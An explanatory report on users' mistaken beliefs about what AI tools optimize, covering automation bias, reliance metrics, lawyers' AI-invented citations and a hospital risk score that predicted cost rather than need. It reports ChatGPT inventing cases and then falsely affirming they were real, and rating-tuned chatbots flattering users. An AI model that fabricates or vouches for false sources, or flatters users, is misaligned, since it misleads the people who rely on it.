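# What Users Think an AI Tool Optimizes: Misunderstanding, Misplaced Reliance and Disclosure

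## What a tool optimizes, what its users believe, and how reliance is measured

An AI tool's target is the measurable quantity that its makers trained, tuned or instructed it to predict or maximize. Its user's goal is whatever that person wants from the tool. Often the two are close enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. For example, a spam filter that predicts which messages people will mark as junk does roughly what its users want. But many goals, such as good health, a fair price or a true answer, are hard to measure. Developers then use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal, and people may use the tool believing that it measures the goal itself.

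Such beliefs matter once people act on them. Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is different from saying one trusts it. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. A delegation error happens earlier, when someone hands a system a task they should have kept or checked, or keeps one the system would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures. The yearly number of incidents involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. Three language models labelled the reports and one author validated the labels, so the counts are rough.

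### Where a target comes from

Many tools predict an outcome. Developers choose one column in the records of past cases and fit a model to predict it, so the outcome has to be one that was recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a doctor thinks about medical need and an employer about job performance, but databases hold neither. They hold proxies, such as the cost of care or a supervisor's review. The paper uses the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label a model predicts. The label may measure the outcome badly, and the decision itself may change the label. For example, a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving the patient's health. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) says such proxies often differ considerably from the way professionals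 think, giving the example of a health score that predicted cost.

Other tools maximize a score. A social media feed, for example, may rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. For a chatbot, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then tune the chatbot to score well on it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the learned reward as a proxy for what people prefer, and argues that a gap between the two would remain even if training optimized the reward perfectly. *Position* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the raters, who want accurate answers when asked in the abstract but in the moment reward the answer that feels right given what they already believe. A chatbot tuned on such ratings could well become sycophantic, tending to agree with users and flatter them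 even when they are wrong.

A tool's target can also come from its owner's instructions. A company that builds a shop assistant on a general-purpose model can give it instructions, such as to recommend certain brands first, and can change them overnight without retraining the model. Users seldom see these instructions. One product may combine a model tuned on ratings, a ranking formula and written instructions.

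### Misjudging the target, the scope or the reliability

A user can misjudge at least three things about a tool: its target, its scope and its reliability. Users misjudge the target when, for example, they take a prediction of cost for a measure of illness. They misjudge the scope when they use the tool outside the tasks and conditions for which its makers built and tested it. Even users who know what a tool predicts and use it within its scope can misjudge its reliability, for example by thinking it errs once in a hundred times when it errs once in ten.

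Users easily misjudge a chatbot's scope because it will answer almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion of universal competence" that hides weaknesses in particular fields. In a version of this mistake described in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), an assistant's fluent writing leads users to assume it can work out goals they never stated, so they delegate badly specified problems to it. The paper notes that people also ask for too little, giving generic commands when the system could do something much more specific.

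A user who checks some of a tool's outputs will eventually catch failures, which helps correct mistakes about its reliability. Mistakes about what the tool optimizes are harder to correct, because the tool may be working exactly as designed. Its maker's accuracy figure will usually measure how often it meets its actual target, so a high figure reinforces the user's mistake.

Psychologists call these beliefs a mental model, a person's working picture of what a system does and how it works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, give the example of a novice who thinks that a computer shows whatever one types and remembers it after one presses "save". This model is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching off without saving will lose the work. It is a functional model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, whereas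 a structural model covers how and why the system works internally. Neither kind guarantees that a person knows what the system optimizes. Someone may use a feed expertly, and even know that it compares them with similar users, without knowing what quantity the ranking maximizes.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that researchers still use, makes finer distinctions. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Factors such as workload and time pressure affect whether trust leads to reliance, so an operator may trust a machine and still not use it. Trust rests on three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how dependably it does it. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it and whether the person is using it as they intended.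 A mistake about the target or scope is therefore a mistake about purpose, while a mistake about reliability concerns performance.

Lee and See describe operators inferring a system's process from the performance they observe, and the designers' intent from the process. This inference goes wrong predictably when users misjudge what a tool optimizes. They see the tool do well at something visible and conclude that its makers built it for the users' purpose.

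### Automation bias

Even users who know that a tool is fallible tend to rely on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite contrary evidence or without checking other evidence. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening.

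The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the effect in airline-type cockpits in *Automation Bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) later tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without it. Later work treats their comparison, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, as the classic one. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

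The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and only one student followed none. Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot explain these errors, because students estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors.

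Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid improved their performance on the many events it got right and worsened it on the few it got wrong. A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, showing a "verify" prompt on the screen and telling students they must verify every directive made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced only one of them. Students who received the explanation followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many of the events on which the aid was silent.

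*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* comes closer to professional practice than experiments in which students press buttons for course credit. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had recommendations with no planted errors, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot.

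Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Doctors in the clean-advice group averaged 84.9% and those in the flawed-advice group 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The clean-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the flawed-advice group in 76.1%. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were sound, so the average probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone. Because the errors were deliberate, it measures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often current models produce it.

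Experience seems to reduce misplaced reliance on AI but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

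### Counting good and bad reliance

To say that people rely too much or too little on advice, researchers need to compare how good the advice was with how people responded to it. The simplest scheme for this comparison has four cells.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

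Commission errors fall in the lower left cell. Omission errors fit less neatly, unless an aid's silence counts as advice that no action is needed.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure reliance in roughly this way. They point out that the table does not separate users who relied on correct advice from those who reached the same answer independently. Most recent experiments therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then let the person revise. This allows two cleaner measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, since people can warmly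 trust a system that merely agrees with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople, so the results may not apply to experts at work.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a deeper objection to the four cells: they don't distinguish between two failings that call for different remedies. A person who follows bad advice may be following the AI too often, or may be following it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions.

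Their method considers only the cases where the human's own answer differs from the AI's, and defines the reliance level as the share of those in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares four scores:

- R₀, the baseline: the score from always going with the AI or always going with the human, whichever is better on average.
- R, the benchmark: the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given all that.
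- Rₘ: the score of the same ideal decision-maker, if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but free to choose when.
- B: the real person's score.

The most that combining human and AI could add is Δ = R − R₀. Reliance loss, (R − Rₘ)/Δ, is the share of that gain lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rₘ − B)/Δ, is the share lost by failing to tell good advice from bad.

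Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60. An ideal judge who could always tell when the AI is right would follow it 60 times and score 100. If the person also follows it 60 times, but at random, they will be right on about 36 of the questions where they follow it and 16 of those where they don't, for a total of 52. They would have scored 60 by following the AI every time. Their reliance level is perfect, since it matches the ideal judge's, so the whole loss is discrimination loss.

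Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal judge would have. But correcting only how often they followed it would have improved their performance very little, because most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The benchmark is generous, since Guo and colleagues computed it from the same answers they used it to evaluate, though a more conservative version led them to the same conclusion. If they are right, advice to "trust AI less" would have helped these participants little, because they needed some sign of which answers to doubt.

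*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, tested such a sign. The treatment group saw ChatGPT-5.1's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. Three of six recommendations again contained planted errors. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the treatment group saw both cues together, the trial can't separate their effects.

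### When the tool is right about the wrong thing

All these measures need a standard for what counts as "right", and experimenters usually use the label that the model predicts. Guerdan and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the human-AI experiments they examined address target variable bias at all. As a result, a person who follows advice that is correct about the proxy label but useless for the goal is counted as relying appropriately.

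A small calculation shows how much that gap can matter. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice and is right about its target 90% of the time, and the target and the user's goal call for the same answer in 70% of cases. The tool serves the goal when it is right and the two match, and also when it is wrong and they don't, because the errors then cancel. If the tool's errors are independent of the mismatches, it serves the goal in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, or 66% of cases. A user who would be right 75% of the time alone and sees the advertised 90% expects delegating to raise their accuracy by 15 percentage points, but it lowers their accuracy by 9 points.

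Making the tool more accurate would not make delegation worthwhile for this user, because even a tool that never erred about its target would serve the goal in only 70% of cases, which is worse than working alone. At 90% accuracy, delegating is better than working alone only if target and goal match in more than about 81% of cases. The independence assumption matters. If all the tool's errors fell where target and goal diverge, it would serve the goal 80% of the time, and delegating would be worthwhile. If they all fell where the two agree, it would serve the goal 60% of the time.

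The same numbers give a rough estimate of the value of disclosure, meaning any statement, label, explanation or demonstration that shows users a system's target, scope or weak spots. A user who learns only that the tool serves their goal 66% of the time will stop delegating and return to 75%, a gain of 9 points. A user who can identify the mismatched cases can handle those themselves and delegate the rest. If they are equally good at both kinds of case, they reach 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 85.5%.

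### Four levels at which to test a disclosure

Whether a disclosure works depends on what is measured, and researchers have used four kinds of measure. They can test understanding by asking users afterwards what the tool optimizes or where it fails. They can test perception by asking users to rate the tool's trustworthiness, usefulness or fairness. They can test behaviour by recording whether users accept the output, check it, override it or stop delegating. Finally, they can test how well users tell good output from bad, where an improvement is a smaller discrimination loss in Guo and colleagues' terms.

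Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had learned how a writing assistant works understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Changes in behaviour can also be misleading. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are good, and a warning cuts acceptance of good and bad ones alike from 80% to 60%, users accept 6 bad recommendations instead of 8. An experimenter who counts only overreliance would see an improvement, but users also accept only 54 good recommendations instead of 72.

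## Lawyers who used chatbots as search engines

Lawyers' mistakes with chatbots are unusually well documented. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, and judges can demand a sworn explanation when a citation is false. The resulting records often show what a lawyer did and what they say they believed at the time.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, filed in February 2022, Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on the airline's flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had sued after the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents showing that a bankruptcy could pause the deadline.

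Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised law in New York for 30 years. He had learned about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles, and had never used it professionally, according to a news report on the Washington Courts website. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of case law, and its account with a smaller service gave only limited access to federal cases. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he testified he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

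Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and then to supply cases to support the argument. It produced cases with party names, courts, years and page references. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. According to Inner City Press, Schwartz told the judge that he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and cited it anyway because he thought some cases could not be found on Google.

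He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT said that it and the other cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT had no case database to consult, so this answer was just another likely continuation of a conversation that already treated the case as real, and it added no evidence. Asking again would have been a reasonable check if the tool retrieved documents, since a second search might expose a mistake in the first.

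Schwartz's belief also led him to misread the evidence against it. When he couldn't find a case elsewhere, he could take this as a sign that ChatGPT searched more widely than other tools. "My reaction was, ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he testified.

Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases either, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filings, submitted texts of the opinions with an affidavit in April 2023 (LoDuca, 2023). The texts had also come from ChatGPT, and six of the decisions did not exist. He warned that the texts might be incomplete and contain "only what is made available by online database".

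In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to notify their client and every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) quotes him as finding nothing "inherently improper" in using AI, as long as lawyers make sure their filings are accurate. He faulted the lawyers for standing by the fake cases until late May, long after Avianca had questioned them.

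Schwartz had an interest in presenting his mistake as innocent. According to Legal Dive, Castel found that Schwartz had been untruthful when he stated earlier that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research. His testimony alone is therefore weak evidence of what he believed, though surveys and interviews suggest that the belief he described is common.

### Later filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions in cases where someone filed material invented by AI, usually called "hallucinations". The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

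Charlotin's quarterly counts are now falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter, although late additions may raise the figure. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small. But he does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and his database omits fabrications that nobody notices.

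Some penalties have become much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions for a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Scientists make the same mistake, although they can often look up a reference in seconds. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

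### Why a language model guesses

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers feed the model existing text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over a very large body of text, reducing the penalty pushes the model's probabilities towards the patterns in what people have written.

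The penalty does not measure whether a legal case exists. Legal citations have a rigid form, with party names followed by a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model can learn this form from many examples. For a famous case, the most probable numbers are likely to be right. For an obscure case, or a point that no court has decided, the model may spread its probability over many plausible names and numbers, and the system then picks among them. Lawyers seldom write "I don't know" where a citation belongs, so next-word training does little to make the model produce those words there.

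Developers then tune the model on sample answers and people's ratings, which can also teach it to flatter. Tuning could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the rewards may favour guessing. A rater who doesn't look up the citations may prefer an answer that cites many cases to one that cites none.

Tests create a similar incentive when they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost k points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point, and about 95% for a lawyer who loses 20 times as much from a false citation as they gain from a true one. A model tuned to score well on tests that don't penalize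 wrong answers will therefore give many answers that this lawyer would be better off without.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

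These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so they don't show how often it is wrong overall. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that answered only 40% correctly but guessed wrong on 11% of the rest would be wrong on about 7%. Still, the range suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing and that next-word prediction doesn't make it inevitable.

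### When the chatbot really does search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and some legal research products retrieve cases from a database and pass them to a language model. Someone who thinks of such a product as a search engine is partly right. Lin warns against the opposite mistake of treating "just autocomplete" as a full description of a system that also has search and other tools.

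But the model still writes the answer, and it can misstate the search results or add something that isn't in them. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that legal tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may well do better.

A senior English prosecutor relied on a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*, when she decided to continue prosecuting a child. She later explained that she had meant a real case from 2009. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the High Court called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. The court did not say where the citation came from. The *Guardian* understands that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor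 Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may not have intended to use a chatbot.

Access to real cases also changes which errors remain. Anyone can catch an invented case by looking up its citation, and Hicks describes a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. It takes a careful read to find that a real case does not support the point it is cited for. A brief can also look normal and still have other faults. In tests of AI-written briefs that Hicks mentions, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily.

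A lawyer who knows that a brief contains AI errors may still correct only the visible ones. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents found invented quotations in a brief he had revised with AI. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Charlotin's database consists mostly of fake citations, so the recent fall in its numbers may overstate how much AI-assisted filings have improved.

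### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a question. They weighted the sample to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the survey's public data.

| Answer chosen | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
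| Guessing which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Using chatbots did not seem to correct these beliefs. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. Only 51% of all respondents knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up, and users did slightly worse than non-users (49% versus 52%). Some who chose the database may have been thinking of a chatbot that searches the web, which none of the four options quite describes. Mishra's suspicion that the database belief leads people to trust false answers is plausible, but the survey did not measure reliance.

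*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in which 19 ChatGPT users drew and explained how they thought it produced a response. Four treated it as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight described a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines the results. Six described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that generates each word in turn with some randomness.

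The "super searcher" is almost exactly what Schwartz said he had imagined, and it leads to the wrong expectation about citations. A searcher may return an irrelevant case or miss a good one, but it has no obvious way to return a case that no court decided. The "stochastic parrot" model, held by six people who all had technical backgrounds, makes invented cases easy to predict. The sample is too small to show how common each belief is, and the study was about privacy, so it did not test whether people with the "stochastic parrot" model checked more answers.

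### Trust that carries over between tasks

A lawyer may first use a chatbot to polish a letter, see that it writes well, and then trust it with legal research. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to another. In the study, 240 people worked through three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

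Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in one of six orders, for 7,200 rounds across all participants. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who finishes a writing task thinking the tool is 90% reliable would start legal research with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finishes at 50%. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were also more likely to let it answer.

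Beliefs were also slow to change within a task. Participants adjusted them in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would prescribe given how firmly they held their starting beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a tool is 80% accurate and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate by about 7 points, but a typical participant would lower it by less than 4.

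Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error because the three accuracy levels were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants didn't know the levels were unrelated and could reasonably expect a system that does well at one task to be somewhat better at others. Some people may also rate any AI highly, although the statistical model allowed for stable differences between people.

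The AI in the experiment was worst at the language task, whereas chatbots usually write well, so the experiment did not directly test whether good writing creates misplaced trust in research. Participants also saw the correct answer after every round. A lawyer gets no such feedback from a chatbot and may learn that a case is invented only when an opponent looks for it, so mistaken trust could last longer in practice. However, trust carried over from earlier professional use can't explain Schwartz's mistake, because he had never used a chatbot professionally before.

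### Notices, court rules and disclaimers

The most common disclosure is a short notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and showed others no warning. The notice did not change how the students responded to diagnostic advice. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

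These results make sense if users already accept that any tool can err. A lawyer who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine can read "can make mistakes" as a warning about irrelevant results or outdated cases and still believe that every case it returns exists, because the notice covers how reliable the tool is but not what it optimizes.

Source citations worked better in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, apparently because they make an answer easier to check. But they help only if someone looks them up and finds a real document. In *Mata*, ChatGPT supplied detailed citations for cases it had invented.

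Some courts require lawyers to check their citations. A 2026 rule in one US state, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers can follow such a rule without understanding how a chatbot works. Nobody appears to have tested its effect separately, and the fall in Charlotin's count coincided with better models and heavier penalties. The rule may not help, since telling students that they must verify every directive made no difference in flight simulations run by Skitka and colleagues.

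A lawyer may also sign a filing without having done any of the research, as LoDuca did. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute, avoided the $3,000 sanctions imposed on the other two.

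*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three disclosures in a randomized experiment with 400 people. Participants answered either logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT or numerical-estimation questions, saw advice from a language model, and could then change their answers. Some saw a permanent disclaimer beside the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

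Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, and both made people spend longer on the advice. The disclaimer did best, improving appropriate reliance on the LSAT questions without significantly increasing the time people took, but not on the estimation questions. The LSAT result is more encouraging than most evidence on general warnings, but LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, whereas a lawyer has to look outside the chatbot to find out whether a case exists. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well, since it generally rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected it.

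## A hospital risk score that predicted cost

US health systems used a common risk score to find patients with complex medical needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the score predicted how much those patients' care would cost. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the score understated how sick Black patients were. A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but doctors who used the score had no comparable check, because it predicted what its makers had built it to predict.

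### How the score selected patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

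At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

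There were sensible reasons to predict spending. Insurers record every payment, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost and need are highly correlated. The programme also aimed partly to save money, and the most expensive patients seemed to offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's usual target. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not reveal a gap between cost and need.

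But these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient may also be expensive for reasons that extra nursing cannot change, such as a planned operation.

### Equal scores, unequal sickness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's costs and health in the following year.

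The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

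Lower spending explains the gap. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

Suppose spending is proportional to sickness within each group, but one group receives only $800 of care for every $1,000 spent on equally sick people in another. If a patient from each group has the same predicted cost, the patient from the first group will be 25% sicker (1,000/800 = 1.25), even if the score predicts cost perfectly.

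To estimate how many Black patients the score excluded, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from swapping patients, not from an actual model. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

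| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model selected. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness. Which model is better depends on the programme's purpose, and a health system that only wanted to find expensive patients could reasonably keep the one that predicts cost.

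### What doctors did with the score

Doctors could have corrected the error, since they saw information from patients' records and had a say in who joined. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. By this measure, doctors made about a tenth of the possible correction, and even that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test.

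Doctors also did not seem to favour sicker patients among those with similar scores. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under simulated random selection and 6.4% under simulated selection by predicted health. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices, such as a patient's willingness to take part. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, and the simulations could not include everything that doctors knew.

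The study did not measure what clinicians believed the score meant. Some may have thought it measured sickness. Others may have known that it predicted cost but lacked the time to review each case, or assumed that the hospital wanted expensive patients. The enrolment figures fit all of these explanations. The study shows that relying on the proxy gave sick patients a lower priority, but it can't show how much of the harm came from clinicians misunderstanding what the score predicted. Doctors' beliefs may have mattered little for patients above the automatic cutoff.

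### How decisions get into the data

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram to distinguish the ways a proxy can go wrong. The diagram includes the outcome people care about (Y\*), its proxy (Y), the information available to the model (X), the information only the human has (Z) and the decision (D). Arrows show which of these can affect which others.

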